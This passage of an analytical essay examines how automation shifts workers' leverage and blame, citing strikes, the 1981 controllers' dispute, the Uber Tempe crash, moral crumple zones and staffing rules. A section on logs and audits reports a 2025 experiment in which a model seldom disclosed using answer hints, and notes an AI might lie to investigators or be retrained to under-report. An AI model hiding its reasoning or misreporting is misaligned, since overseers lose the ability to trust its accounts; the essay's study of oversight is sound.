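About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers ran the air traffic control system. If they worked six-day weeks, these 5,900 people did as much work as about 7,100 people working five-day weeks. The government also reduced the workload by limiting flights at the busiest airports. Airlines flew perhaps half of their usual flights at first, and soon about 80 percent.

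| Dispute | Staff lost | Who carried on | Output kept | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood River, 1962–63 | 2,100 | Supervisors, number unknown | None for two months, then part | Over 5 months |
| Regina, 2019–20 | 689–800 | Managers and replacements, perhaps under half the usual number | Stayed in operation, volume unclear | 201 days |
| Beaumont, 2021–22 | About 650 | Managers and temporary workers, number unclear | Stayed in operation, volume unclear | 10 months |
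| Air traffic control, 1981 | About 11,350 | About 5,900 at first | About half of flights, then about 80% | Staffing took most of a decade to recover |

The controllers were right that training replacements would take years, but they lost because the system could run tolerably with far fewer people in the meantime. The output lost per day in the leverage formula must therefore be the loss that remains after managers, overtime and rationing have reduced it as far as possible.

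These cases probably make the minimum crew look smaller than it is. An employer can put off maintenance and training for a few months, and people can work long hours for a while. Also, many of the managers had presumably learned the job by doing it. A company that had automated the work for 20 years might have no such managers, and its last operators could win a strike that their predecessors would have lost.

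### From coal to oil

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that the way countries moved their energy shaped how much power workers had. Coal came from a few large fields and travelled along a few railways and canals to ports and factories. Many people had to dig, load and carry it. Miners worked in small groups underground, where supervisors rarely saw them, and were used to making their own decisions. Together with railway workers and dockers, they could cut off most of a country's energy. Mitchell thinks this helped workers in Europe and North America win the vote, trade union rights and social insurance.

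Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines did much of what miners and railwaymen had done. Strikes in one port or country also mattered less, because tankers could change course and companies could send oil from elsewhere. Mitchell argues that American planners after the Second World War encouraged Western Europe to switch from coal to oil partly to weaken its miners.

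Critics object that he attributes too much to technology. Coal did not bring democracy to the Soviet Union, and British miners lost both the long lockout of 1926 and the strike of 1984–85. Ten years before that strike, they had reduced the electricity supply enough to put industry on a three-day week. They held the same position in the economy in 1984, but the government was much better prepared. It had built up large stocks of coal, and power stations burned more oil during the strike.

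Oil workers have also stopped a country. In Iran in 1978, about 37,000 strikers cut output from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, a drop of roughly 120 barrels a day per striker, and the Shah fell within months. Mitchell's argument holds up better as a claim about how many people could take part. With oil, fewer people could stop the economy, but those at the wells could still do great damage.

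### If nobody needs the workers

Full automation would continue the shift that Mitchell describes. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. If AI does the work, people no longer bring in taxes and profits, so the incentive to pay for schools, roads and welfare disappears. If machines also fight and run the ministries, people have fewer ways to threaten those in power.

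Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens. They expect the effect of AI to be stronger, because oil states still need people to run them and will eventually run out of oil.

Drago and Laine's own examples show how much results can vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists whose study they quote, attribute such differences to how threatened rulers feel. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and still has good public services. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when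 a government has another source of money. But Norway has always needed its workers, officials and soldiers, so its experience doesn't test the whole argument.

People might lose their leverage even if they kept their jobs. borretti.me's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* considers a future in which machines make the goods and people work as therapists, personal chefs or fitness instructors. If all the podcasters in the world went on strike, nothing much would happen. The essay argues that to have power, a group must be able to coordinate and must either have weapons or do essential work. Services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, but strikes in the other 20 percent can paralyse the country. On this view, office workers already depend on lorry drivers and dockers for their political weight.

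The essay admits that its argument is hard to disprove, because democracy could look perfectly healthy until machines took over the last essential jobs. It also suggests, more optimistically, that the people with jobs and guns may prefer to keep existing institutions going to avoid chaos.

The American staffing estimate suggests roughly when workers would lose the power to stop the economy. With AI in every control room, most operators would lose it, but the 3.5 million hands-on workers and suppliers would keep it until robots took over their work too.

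Moody describes a smaller version of this disagreement, about Amazon. The researcher Nantina Vgontzas argues that AI-directed work in its warehouses has largely cancelled out workers' positional power. Moody thinks that people can still interrupt the flow wherever goods pass between conveyor belts, robots and lorries. If he is right, the workers who move goods across these gaps have leverage for as long as the gaps remain.

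The last operators might therefore gain power as everyone else lost it. In the refinery example, leverage rose from 6,000 barrels per worker to 60,000 when the crew shrank from 500 to 50. If AI could then take over within an hour of a walkout, leverage would fall to about 80 barrels per worker. This drop could be sudden, and the operators might not expect it, since the owner could develop the replacement system in secret. Operators who expected to become replaceable would also have a reason to strike before that happened.

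### Would the crew act for the public?

A crew that can stop the economy could in principle protect everyone else's interests, for example by refusing to cut off a rebellious city or by demanding that the government keep paying for schools. The historical record gives some reason to expect such refusals but little reason to expect such demands.

Refusing an order takes little organisation, and the meaning of a refusal is usually clear. Bargaining over policy is harder. Shortly before the 1977 Ulster strike, one of the unionist parties that opposed it warned that a strike "can only bring something down" and could not build anything up. The outcomes of the 1974 and 1977 strikes support this view. The 1974 strikers destroyed the agreement they opposed, but their successors in 1977 wanted a new form of government and did not come close to getting one.

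It is also unclear who would speak for the public. The Northern Ireland Executive that fell in 1974 had a majority in the Assembly, but its opponents had won 11 of the region's 12 seats in the British Parliament that February, with just over half the vote. Many strikers believed they were defending the majority, while Catholics saw a Protestant minority of workers, backed by gunmen, destroy a government that had Catholic members.

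Well-paid crews have mostly fought for themselves or for people like them. The American controllers asked for a $10,000 raise and a 32-hour week, and few other workers supported them. The historian Nelson Lichtenstein, whom Moody cites, found that unofficial strikes at General Motors after 1937 helped workers in key positions but divided them from colleagues who lost work when a stoppage spread. In the winter of 2002–03, managers and technicians at Venezuela's state oil company, some of the country's best-paid employees, tried to force out Hugo Chávez, the elected president. They said they were saving democracy, and they cut oil output from about 3 million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of them, ran the industry with soldiers, retired workers and contractors, and stayed in office for another decade.

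High pay makes a refusal more expensive. A worker who went on strike for two weeks in Ulster lost about 4 percent of a year's wages. An operator who earns $2 million a year for loyalty, as in the earlier selectorate example, and could earn $60,000 elsewhere would lose 97 percent of that income every year after being dismissed. The operator might still refuse to help with a massacre, but would be less likely to risk the job over school budgets.

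Katy Fox-Hodess, who studies dockworkers, argues in the book Moody reviews that governments are also more likely to intervene in strikes in more strategic industries. President George W. Bush used a court order to end a dispute at the West Coast ports in 2002, and President Biden signed a law that prevented a national rail strike in 2022. Other unions could have supported the dockers and railway workers, though few did. If a crew of 500 did all of a country's essential work, there would be no other essential workers to strike in sympathy.

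A small crew may also lack colleagues who would make it more cautious. After workers at Ballylumford power station voted against joining the 1977 strike, Paisley complained that the managing director, senior executives and canteen staff had all voted, and claimed that the key electricity workers had supported him. He had a motive to say so, but if he was right, a station employing only those key workers would have joined the strike.

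## Who answers when few people are in charge

When 50 people run a system that used to need 5,000, it is much easier to find out who was operating it when something went wrong, though it may be no easier to decide who was responsible.

In a large organisation, it is hard to decide who is responsible for a decision because so many people contribute to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, an article first printed in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. Suppose a city's drinking water makes people ill after an engineer chose a cheaper filter, an official cut inspections, a manager ignored a test result and the mayor approved the budget. Each can blame the other three. Thompson preferred to judge each person by whether their own actions or omissions helped cause the harm, and to excuse those who acted in ignorance or under compulsion.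 He thought that the common responses, blaming the mayor for being in charge or blaming the whole department, distort the idea of responsibility.

Braham and van Hees argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that philosophers have been too quick to find gaps in individual responsibility. Suppose a committee of five approves the cheaper filter unanimously, when three votes would have been enough. No single vote changed the result, so each member could claim to have made no difference. But each vote was a necessary part of some group of three that could have approved the filter, and on their account that makes it a cause. In later work, Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the water case looks fragmented, because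 the engineer is responsible for the filter and the official for the missing inspections, though perhaps nobody is responsible for the combination.

Suppose that five operators and an AI system replace the water department. The engineer and the inspectors are gone, but other people now contribute to the outcome, including the developers who trained the AI, the executive who bought it and the regulator who approved it. As many people may be involved as before, but most of them did their part years earlier and somewhere else, so the five operators are simply the easiest to find.

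### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame may fall on an operator who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead "protects the integrity of the technological system", according to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry.

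A company might deliberately arrange for an operator to take the blame for a system's failure, but this also happens by accident, because an operator's mistake is easier to see than a design decision. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Many early accounts still attributed the accident to operator error.

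Holding one person responsible for a machine can be fair. American aviation rules make the captain directly responsible for a flight, although software does most of the flying. Captains know this when they take the job, and they have years of training and the authority to overrule the autopilot or refuse to take off. It is much less fair to hold an operator responsible after a few weeks' training and with no say in how the system works.

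### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and a summary by the news site Smart Cities Dive give this sequence:

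| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but does not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Its label for her changes several times, and it fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up at the road |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |

Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It had also designed the car not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to act. If the car had braked from 45 miles an hour at a typical emergency rate of 0.7 g, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 19 miles an hour instead of 39.

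Uber had made other decisions that left more to the operator. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. In late 2017 it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so nobody was sitting beside the operator to notice that she wasn't watching the road.

Connecticut Public (2018) reported that Vasquez told investigators she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display and had not used her phones until she called 911. Video from inside the car suggested otherwise. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking towards her phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency,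 as well as Herzberg's own crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The NTSB also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people can't keep their attention on an uneventful display for long. Uber could therefore have expected some of its operators to become distracted.

A county prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

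Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. Elish's idea fits better with what happened to everyone else. Nobody who removed the second operator or switched off the car's automatic braking was criminally charged, although the NTSB thought several of these decisions had made the testing more dangerous.

Removing the last operator may shift attention back to the company. In January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB lists only the local police and Waymo as parties to its investigation. There is no driver to blame, so investigators will have to look at the software and the people responsible for it.

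### Four conditions

It seems fair to hold an operator responsible for a machine if they know enough to recognise the danger, have time to act, have the authority to stop the machine, and leave a record of what they saw and did. Vasquez met all four conditions, so her conviction is defensible.

The conditions get harder to meet as the number of machines grows. Suppose an operator checks the machines in turn, taking 30 seconds on each. Suppose also that a fault becomes visible two minutes before it does harm, and that no alarm sounds.

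| Machines per operator | Time between checks | Chance of seeing the fault in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Close to 100% |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 40% |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 4% |

An operator with 100 machines who misses such a fault has probably done nothing wrong. If the machines have ten of these faults a year, the operator will miss nine or ten however hard they work. Whoever gave one person 100 machines could have calculated this beforehand, and by Thompson's test they bear most of the blame.

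Good alarms would let one operator oversee more machines, but an operator who relies on them is responsible for responding to alarms and can't be responsible for a fault the software missed. Someone who has watched one crane for years may also recognise an odd movement, but an operator with 100 cranes doesn't know each one that well and has to trust the screen.

An operator may have a stop button but little real authority to use it. Stopping one of 100 machines costs little. But if a fault might affect all of them, the operator has to decide within minutes whether to halt the whole site, and may be fired if it was a false alarm. The British method for assessing control rooms includes checking whether operators feel free to shut down a plant despite the cost, and the same check applies to highly automated sites.

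The log has to include what was on the operator's screen, because one that contains only "approved, 14:32" is enough to blame the operator but not to show whether the approval was reasonable.

One remedy is to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong, as the title of Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) suggests. British banking regulators have done this since 2016 by requiring banks to name a senior manager for each main area of the business. They can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A similar rule could require an automated port or power company to name the executive who sets the number of machines per operator. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for cars. Once fully in force, it will generally make the person in the driver's seat immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and hold an authorised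 company responsible instead.

### Witnesses and dissenters

Employees who object to a decision also create evidence about it. The supervisor who asked for a second board operator at Texas City might have saved lives if managers had listened, and his request later showed that they had known about the risk. Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, emailed executives and lawyers to say that the test cars were routinely having accidents and that some operators lacked proper training. If AI had been running the test programme, there might have been no employee to send that warning.

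Investigators can compare several accounts when the staff is large. If one person works alone, the only witness may also be the only suspect, and in many countries a suspect can refuse to answer questions. A second worker can tell investigators what the first one did, unless both were to blame.

Courts and legislatures rely on questioning people. A parliamentary committee that wants to know why a city lost its electricity can call the dispatcher, the dispatcher's manager and the official who gave the order. It can compare their answers, and each of them risks punishment for lying. If software carried out the order, the committee can call only the person who gave it and perhaps an engineer from the developer. It could also question the AI, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI from lying, and its owner may have altered it since the event.

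### Logs, audits and AI informants

Machine records can replace some of this evidence and improve on part of it. The camera footage from the Uber car was a better record of where Vasquez was looking than her own account, and the car's data timed her steering to a fiftieth of a second. But nobody had a recording of the discussions in which Uber decided to drop the second operator. Companies usually record operators far more closely than executives, so relying on logs could make the crumple zone worse. Logs of automated systems should therefore show who changed the software, who set staffing levels and who overrode a warning.

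The owner of an automated system usually controls its logs. If an outside body held copies, a company or government could not quietly delete the record. Someone would still have to read the logs, and Anthropic's staff read only about 50 of its agents' transcripts a week.

Logs are also a more reliable record of what an AI did than of why it did it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints to the answers, then checked whether the models mentioned using the hints. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about 25 percent of the time. Newer models may explain their answers more accurately, but investigators should still check a model's explanation against other evidence, as they would a human witness's account.

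Outside auditors can do that checking if they have enough access. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a good model because it can demand evidence after an accident and publishes what it finds. It does not assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of civil damages suits. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but victims have to build their case from other evidence. AI companies have more control over what their auditors publish, as METR found at Anthropic.

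An AI could also report wrongdoing itself. Unlike an employee, it has no career to protect, and it could read every instruction. Suppose it reviews a million decisions a year, of which 100 are seriously wrong. It reports 90 percent of those and also, by mistake, 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That makes 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so only 8 percent of the reports are correct. If each report takes ten hours to investigate, the work would occupy about six people full time. That is few compared with the staff that automation removes, and probably worth the money, but the six would have to work for an outside body rather than for the people they investigate. The company could also retrain the AI to report less, so the outside body would need to test it regularly with invented cases.

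### What the law requires

Some laws and contracts require a person even where a machine could do the job. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. These abilities closely resemble the conditions for fair blame, but the article does not limit how many systems one person can oversee.

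The strictest part covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Member states can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, which can exempt many of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

None of this applies yet, because human oversight is among the duties that lawmakers agreed to delay (Pinsent Masons, 2026). The start date for most stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A company can also keep selling a system model that was on the market before the new date without meeting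 the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If an employee costs €50,000 a year, that pays for 10 to 16 percent of one person's time. Keeping one overseer at a screen around the clock would take 4.9 employees and cost €245,000 a year, so the Commission evidently had in mind someone who checks the system only occasionally.

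### Two people on a train

Since June 2024 the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has required at least two people on most trains. In the 1960s a crew had about five. Smaller railroads can keep long-standing one-person operations and, if they carry no hazardous cargo, start new ones by notifying the FRA. The largest railroads have to prove that one person would be at least as safe as two before they can run a train that way.

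FRA began work on the rule after a disaster in Canada. In July 2013 a lone engineer parked a train of crude oil for the night near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The train rolled downhill, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Prosecutors charged the engineer and two colleagues with criminal negligence, and a jury acquitted all three. Canadian investigators had found 18 causes and contributing factors, and could not say whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

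The evidence for the rule is thin. FRA itself decided in 2019 that its data did not show one-person crews to be less safe, but a court threw that decision out. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), FRA later relied on longer trains, research into crews' mental workload, and a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents involving human error between 2013 and 2022. Most trains had two-person crews in those years, so the rise is weak evidence about one-person crews. Crew members' accounts are more persuasive. One former engineer described a conductor who ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a child off the track after the horn and bell had failed.

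The court upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026, reasoning that FRA did not have to wait for accidents to prove its case. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reports that the dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, thought FRA had not adequately explained its change of position or considered the cost.

FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. At the 7 percent discount rate it used, that is about $940,000 a year, or roughly the cost of eight conductors at an assumed $120,000 each. The estimate makes sense only if the rule stops almost no railroads from cutting crews. The railroads say that the standard for getting permission to do so is almost impossible to meet, and that the savings they lose are the rule's largest cost. If the rule kept 1,000 conductors in jobs that would otherwise disappear, it would cost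 $120 million a year.

A future administration could try to repeal the rule, so unions want Congress to put it into law. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 in favor, with President Trump's support (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). In July a Senate committee chair was leaning against attaching it to a temporary extension of the transport law (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway*, 2026). The extension that Congress passed runs until 11 December 2026 (Jeans-Gail, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*, 2026), and Congress still has to negotiate the long-term bill.

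### One job per crane

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won their staffing terms by contract. Members of their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), approved the contract with nearly 99 percent of the vote on 25 February 2025, and it runs until 30 September 2030, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reports that, according to a source, the contract rules out full automation. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers can add semi-automated cranes but must add one job for each crane, including the semi-automated cranes they already have.

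The Port of Virginia has 116 such cranes and plans to buy 36 more. If a "job" means one employee, the port would have to add 152 people. At $63 an hour, the top rate at the end of the contract, their basic wages would total about $20 million a year. If a job means a post filled around the clock, the port would need 745 people and pay them $98 million a year. The first reading fits better with Labor Notes' remark that a semi-automated terminal would still need less labour than a conventional one.

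Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy institute, argued in CBS News' *What do dockworkers do, and which parts of the job are automated?* that American ports should halve their labour over ten years, which would make goods cheaper. Daniel Flaming, who co-wrote the union-funded study of the California ports, replied to this kind of argument in Marketplace's *Port automation is a sticking point for dockworkers union*. He said that rough seas shift containers and damage some of them, and that people are better than robots at dealing with that.

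### Staff in name only

An employer can obey a staffing rule without giving the required worker much control over the equipment. In New Jersey, the dockworkers in the added jobs will maintain the cranes instead of operating them. The contract was meant to protect jobs, and it doesn't give anyone more control over what the cranes do. eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) allows a train's second crew member to ride outside the cab if they can talk directly with the engineer. A crew member half a mile back can set a hand brake but can't see a signal that the engineer has missed.

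European law requires two people to confirm a face recognition match separately, but this check could also become a formality. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches a day, and a careful reviewer wrongly confirms 10 percent of them. Two reviewers working independently would both confirm about one false match a day. If the second usually copied the first, they would both confirm close to ten, at the same cost in wages. The law requires separate confirmation for this reason, but a log with two names would look the same in either case.

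Testing can show whether required staff are paying attention. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners see, and count how many the screeners catch. A regulator could do the same with false matches, or with simulated faults on the screen of someone who supervises 100 machines. If operators miss most of the faults, the company needs more operators or better alarms, and its managers can no longer claim they didn't know about the problem.
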